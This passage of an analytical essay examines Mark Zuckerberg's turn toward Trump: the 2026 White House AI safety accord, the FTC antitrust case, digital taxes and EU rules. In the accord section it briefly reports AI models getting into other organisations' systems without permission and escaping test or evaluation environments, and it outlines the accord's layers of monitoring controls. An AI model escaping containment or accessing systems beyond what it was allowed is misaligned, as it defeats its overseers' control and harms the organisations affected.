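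Their reply is particularly awkward for Meta, which has championed open-weight models, because nobody can recall such a model after release. A month of testing for dangerous abilities beforehand therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, which its developer can still restrict or switch off.

Testing was also popular with Trump's own voters. In a poll of Republicans that Kahn cited, 79 per cent wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, commissioned the poll. Its questions may therefore have favoured support for testing and blocking models, but the majorities are large.

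### The September accord

By September, the companies had given the government new reasons to act. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had each reported models reaching beyond their test environments. Several AI chiefs were calling for a slowdown. On 29 September, Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI).

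The accord asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists as follows:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
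3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure problems are fixed.

The signatories were Zuckerberg, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Trump. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

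Zuckerberg's influence is easier to trace here than in May or August. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, reported that the idea for the pledge came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, when they sat together the week before at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Gold had the story from one person familiar with the matter, and two others confirmed it. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch, while Huang helped win over the other guests. These sources are anonymous too, but their account fits Zuckerberg's public role as the executive who explained the terms to reporters outside the White House.

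The accord provides for much less testing than Hassabis's proposal. An outside auditor has to judge whether a company's controls work, not whether each new model is safe to release. The accord gives the government no access to models and no power to delay them. The June order still provides for voluntary access, so Zuckerberg did not undo an existing policy. He gave Trump something to announce that did not require a regulator. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as making self-regulation Washington's response to the safety failures. But Trump had resisted new rules all year and might have accepted a voluntary pledge no matter who drafted it.

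The accord's internal controls are supposed to operate during training, which in one respect makes it better suited to the recent incidents than pre-release testing. Anthropic's models had escaped from evaluation environments while the company was still examining them, so a regulator that first saw a model shortly before launch could have been too late. The controls help only if the companies apply them properly, however, and the accord has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other.

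Newsweek mocked that phrase in a commentary, summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), that called morality perhaps the last word anyone would associate with corporate boardrooms. The objection has some force at Meta, where Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can decide who sits on the board, including the directors who are supposed to oversee the company's AI safety independently. Another weakness is that the auditors report to the boards, so the public cannot know whether a company has kept its word unless it chooses to publish their findings. That makes it hard to say what the signatories have done since September.

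The signatories interpreted the accord differently. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and that the accord was not meant to be the industry's only step. Amodei also called it a start, but added that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. The text allows for the measures to become law eventually. Sacks, by contrast, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump, as if the matter were largely settled.

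Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Read the deal* that Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown. That is consistent with his August essay, since a slowdown would mean a delay of far more than a month. He does not appear to have taken a public position on the legislation that other AI chiefs proposed later in the autumn.

Zuckerberg's access to Trump may also have become less useful. On 6 November, Rowe (2026) reported in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* that the White House had called off the panel after sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections. Zuckerberg had been able to take his objections directly to Trump, who already disliked regulation. If the new Congress writes a testing law, he will have to persuade many members who don't share that dislike, and Trump could help him only by vetoing the bill.

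## How do critics and Zuckerberg explain the shift?

Zuckerberg says he deals with Trump as he would with any president. His critics think he was afraid of Trump, wanted favours from him, or both. A more sympathetic reading is that the Biden administration drove him away. He may well have had all of these motives, but each would lead to somewhat different behaviour by Meta or Trump, and enough has happened since January 2025 to check some of the differences.

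### Working with whoever governs

In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview from April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Meta's inauguration donation and its settlement with Trump felt like "the cost of doing business with an administration". Without discussing the payments, Zuckerberg said that an American company should by default try to have "a productive relationship with whoever is running the government". He said Meta had offered to support earlier administrations too, but that Biden's had not engaged with business. He added that Meta could not get the energy it needed for AI without a dialogue with the government.

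On the *Access* podcast that September, Zuckerberg said "the thing that I want to stay out of is partisan politics". According to Dave Smith's report, Zuckerberg distinguished this from cooperating with governments, which he said Meta would always want to do, especially in the United States but also abroad.

The energy argument is reasonable, but it does not explain why Meta loosened its rules on what Facebook users may post about immigrants. And if Zuckerberg treated all presidents alike, one would expect Meta to have courted Biden similarly, but it reportedly gave nothing to Biden's inauguration in 2021 or to Trump's first in 2017.

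A better point in Zuckerberg's favour is that his rivals did much the same in 2025. The Irish Times' *Big Tech bosses court favour with Trumps at White House dinner* describes the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Apple supporting an AI education scheme led by Melania Trump. Sam Altman of OpenAI, once a critic of Trump, thanked him for being a "pro-business, pro-innovation president". In the Los Angeles Times' *Once a Trump critic, Mark Zuckerberg pivots toward the president* (2025), Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, said that after Trump's decisive win, and with Musk already in the room, she would want to "make sure I'm at the table" if she were Zuckerberg.

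Zuckerberg's conduct was fairly normal for the industry that year, though new for Meta. But the president had threatened tariffs against individual companies, so it is hard to rule out fear as a motive just because other companies behaved the same way.

### Resentment of the Biden administration

In January 2025 Zuckerberg gave a more personal account to Joe Rogan, a popular podcaster who supported Trump. He claimed that Biden officials would "scream" and "curse" at Meta's staff over posts about Covid-19, and complained that the government was attacking American companies instead of defending them, according to Fortune's *Zuckerberg says most companies need more ‘masculine energy’* (2025). Axios' *Zuckerberg on Rogan* (2025) reported that he called Biden's public remark that social media companies were "killing people" by letting misinformation spread a turning point.

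Bloomberg's reporting supports part of this. Riley Griffin and Kurt Wagner spoke to more than 30 current and former Meta employees and a dozen government officials. In a podcast transcript published by NDTV, *Mark Zuckerberg's MAGA Rebrand Sparks Major Policy Shifts At Meta* (2025), Griffin said that Biden's July 2021 remark caused a crisis, and that many employees worked through the night. She and Wagner had seen messages between Zuckerberg, his deputy Sheryl Sandberg and others, who thought the accusation was disingenuous. Griffin called the moment pivotal, but one of many.

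Zuckerberg may also have been listening to different people. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg has turned on the elites, even his own* (2025) noted that he echoed Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, two investors who supported Trump, distrusted government and had long sat on Meta's board. Sandberg and Clegg, who had both worked in government, had left the company or were leaving.

The resentment was probably real, but it doesn't explain the timing well. The Los Angeles Times found that Zuckerberg registered as a Democrat in 2021, the year of Biden's remark. He ended Meta's fact-checking in the United States three and a half years after the remark, two weeks before Trump took office.

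If Zuckerberg had acted on principle, he should also have objected when Trump's officials put pressure on speech, but there is little sign that he did. Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out in August 2025 that Meta had said nothing while the administration searched the social media posts of students and visa applicants for reasons to expel them. That October, Attorney General Pam Bondi said Facebook had removed a group that tracked immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted the company. Meta said the group had broken its rules against coordinated harm, which may be true. But Zuckerberg does not appear to have objected, although he had told Congress a year earlier that he regretted not speaking out about pressure of this kind.

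### Fear of Trump

Trump has encouraged the view that he frightened Zuckerberg into changing course. When a reporter asked in January 2025 whether Meta's new moderation rules were a response to his threats, he answered "Probably", according to OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025). This is weak evidence on its own, because Trump benefits if people think his threats work. Jennifer Mercieca, who studies political rhetoric at Texas A&M University, nevertheless took his answer seriously. "That's how authoritarians keep power," she said in Raw Story's *Most 'bizarre' and 'menacing' quotes from Trump's presser dissected by rhetorician* (2025). Steve Bannon reached a similar conclusion but approved, comparing the tech executives' attendance at the inauguration to Japan's formal surrender in 1945.

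Zuckerberg acted as a frightened person would, addressing Trump's particular grievances and starting before Trump could do anything for him. In July 2024, Trump warned on his social network that he would jail people who cheated in elections, and told "Zuckerbucks" to be careful. By the end of August, Zuckerberg had praised Trump's reaction to an assassination attempt, spoken to him by phone and promised Congress not to repeat his election donations.

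The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg and his wife had already hired Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, in the autumn of 2021 to persuade Trump's aides and other Republicans that the donations had not been partisan. Trump was out of office then and had little power to do favours.

Fear explains less of what Zuckerberg did after the inauguration. By the summer of 2025, Trump was regularly hosting him at the White House, and nobody had charged Zuckerberg with anything. An executive who was still afraid might keep giving money, since Trump can turn on allies quickly, but he would have less reason to keep asking for things, as Zuckerberg did.

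### Favours in return

Newton made the best-known case that Meta was getting something back. Platformer's *Everything Mark Zuckerberg has gotten from Donald Trump so far* (2025) goes through the year month by month. Newton's list includes:

- a January order against federal officials pressing platforms to remove posts;
- a February threat to retaliate against countries that tax or heavily fine American technology companies;
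- a May policy of denying visas to foreign officials who restrict Americans' speech online;
- a July trade investigation of Brazil.

Newton compared Meta's payments to a speeding ticket. *Oligarchs and the Trump Admin* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on the federal government, continues the account to the following spring. It adds Meta's contribution to Trump's $300 million White House ballroom and Meta's appointment of Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, as company president. It counts Zuckerberg's seat on Trump's science and technology council as a benefit he received.

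Newton made a more limited claim than the Revolving Door Project, conceding that many of Trump's measures helped most of the large platforms and that Meta had not got everything it wanted. The Revolving Door Project wrote that Meta escaped digital taxes in India, New Zealand and Canada "as a result" of Trump's February memorandum.

A digital services tax applies to the revenue that a large online company earns in a country, even if the company books its profits elsewhere. For Meta, that means a tax on advertising sales. Canada is the best example for the Revolving Door Project's argument, because it withdrew a 3 per cent tax in June 2025 as part of trade negotiations with Washington. India is a weaker example because, although it dropped a 6 per cent tax on online advertising that spring, it had already abolished a separate 2 per cent levy in 2024, while Biden was president.

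Even where Trump's pressure worked, Zuckerberg was not necessarily behind it. The episode that most suggests his influence came in August 2025. *Mark Zuckerberg could use a favor from Donald Trump* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that Zuckerberg had complained about digital taxes at an unannounced meeting with the president. Days later, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs on countries that impose such taxes.

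Trump had already made much the same threat in February. American negotiators were already bringing up the taxes in trade talks, where they had their own aims, and Alphabet, Amazon and Apple also stood to gain. The policy also predated Zuckerberg's reconciliation with Trump. Trump's first administration opened a trade investigation into France's tax in 2019, and in 2021 Biden announced tariffs over such taxes and immediately suspended them, as Fortune (2025) noted. Trump also likes tariffs, and Brookings' *Are tariffs Big Tech’s new tool against EU regulation?* (2025) observed at the start of his term that this suited the companies' campaign against European rules. Zuckerberg may have affected when Trump posted his threat and how strongly he worded it, but he probably did not change American policy on the taxes.

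### European platform rules

Zuckerberg was open about wanting Trump's help in Europe. In January 2025 he said Meta would work with Trump to "push back on governments around the world" that were "going after American companies". At the Munich Security Conference in February, Kaplan said Meta would raise discriminatory treatment with the president, Fortune (2025) reported. The European Commission replied that its rules were the same for everyone.

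The dispute concerns two European laws. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks, and Zuckerberg has called such laws institutionalised censorship. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest companies use their market power.

There is some direct evidence of Zuckerberg's influence. Griffin reported that he met Vice President JD Vance shortly before an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and that Vance then pressed many of the same ideas on European leaders. She called this "soft influence", which seems right, because Vance was already hostile to European regulation and his speech could not itself repeal any law.

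If Trump were repaying Meta in particular, we would expect him to have pushed hardest on the issues that mattered most to Meta and least to other companies. The most obvious was an April 2025 ruling under the Digital Markets Act that Meta had to offer Europeans a less personalised version of its services, which threatened its advertising business. But in August, Newton wrote that the administration had perhaps attacked this law less forcefully than other European rules. It had put more effort into fighting the Digital Services Act, which also affects Musk's X and Google's YouTube.

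### The antitrust case

Ending the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust suit would have been a favour to Meta alone. The FTC sued in December 2020, during Trump's first term, accusing the company of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to eliminate competitors. It wanted a court to make Meta sell them. The FTC is formally independent, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had said he would "obey lawful orders" if Trump told him to drop the case. His predecessor, Lina Khan, warned in January 2025 that Meta would seek a "sweetheart deal".

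Meta tried to settle. In late March 2025, Zuckerberg phoned Ferguson and offered $450 million, according to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal. The FTC had asked for $30 billion. Ferguson would not accept less than $18 billion and a consent decree, which a court can enforce, and Meta eventually raised its offer to about $1 billion. Trump asked how a settlement would work and at one point told his staff to work on one. In Platformer's *The platforms cash in their chips with Trump*, Newton wrote that it was no longer unthinkable that Trump would force a quick deal.

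Trump's own supporters helped to stop a deal with Zuckerberg. Ben Smith (2025), in *Trump officials sought to stiffen president's spine against Meta*, reported that Ferguson went to the Oval Office on 8 April with Gail Slater, the Justice Department's head of antitrust, and Mike Davis, a combative legal activist. Davis had said on Bannon's *War Room* programme that Zuckerberg "rigged and stole the 2020 election" and that Trump should make no deal with a political enemy. Bannon gave Davis a regular audience among the president's most loyal supporters. One of the Journal's sources said Trump agreed at the meeting to let the trial go ahead.

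Little evidence supports the accusation about 2020. Democratic areas did accept most of the grants, but a later study found no evidence that the grants affected the results. The suspicion was still politically powerful. The Hill's *Meta antitrust trial tests MAGA-tech relationship* (2025) reported that Ferguson said "2020 revealed Meta is different" on the day the trial opened. That same weekend, the administration had exempted smartphones from new tariffs, a large favour to Apple. The distrust of Meta had not faded by March 2026, when Trump put Zuckerberg on his council and the activist Laura Loomer called it a slap in the face to the president's movement, according to Mediaite's *Loomer Fumes At Trump Cozying Up to Zuckerberg*.

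Meta won the case on 18 November 2025. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that Judge James Boasberg required the FTC to prove that Meta held a monopoly at present, not just in the past. He found that the FTC had not proved this. The ruling is hard to count as a favour from Trump, since Obama had appointed Boasberg and the White House had severely criticised him over deportations.

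The government appealed in January 2026, and the FTC announced that the "Trump-Vance FTC" would keep fighting. The appeal looks like further evidence against a bargain, though Trump's officials may just have wanted to beat Boasberg. Bill Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, raised that possibility in The Verge (2026), but he also saw a sensible legal argument for the appeal. The FTC argued in May that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Twenty-eight states, both Republican and Democratic, and the District of Columbia back the Texas Attorney General's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a brief supporting the FTC.

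Meta asked the appeals court in August to uphold its antitrust victory. The FTC was still seeking a reversal on 6 October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Meta and the FTC were also still arguing before a federal judge in November about who has authority over a $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

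The case is therefore strong evidence against the idea that Trump gave Zuckerberg whatever he paid for, but weaker evidence about what Zuckerberg hoped to get. The Journal's sources said he sounded confident on the March call that Trump would back him, which suggests he expected something in return for his efforts. A person familiar with Meta's position said instead that the company bid low because it thought the FTC's case was weak. Boasberg's ruling makes that explanation more plausible.

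### What Zuckerberg does when power changes hands

Griffin reported in May 2025 that Meta was already planning how to win over Democrats in case they returned to power, but expected them to be harder to win over this time, given Zuckerberg's history. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Zuckerberg should now court them about as eagerly as he courted Trump if he wants good relations with whoever governs, but he has much less reason to do so if he moved towards Trump out of conviction. Overtures to Democrats wouldn't show whether he was acting out of fear or ordinary business sense, because a Democratic Congress can investigate Meta.
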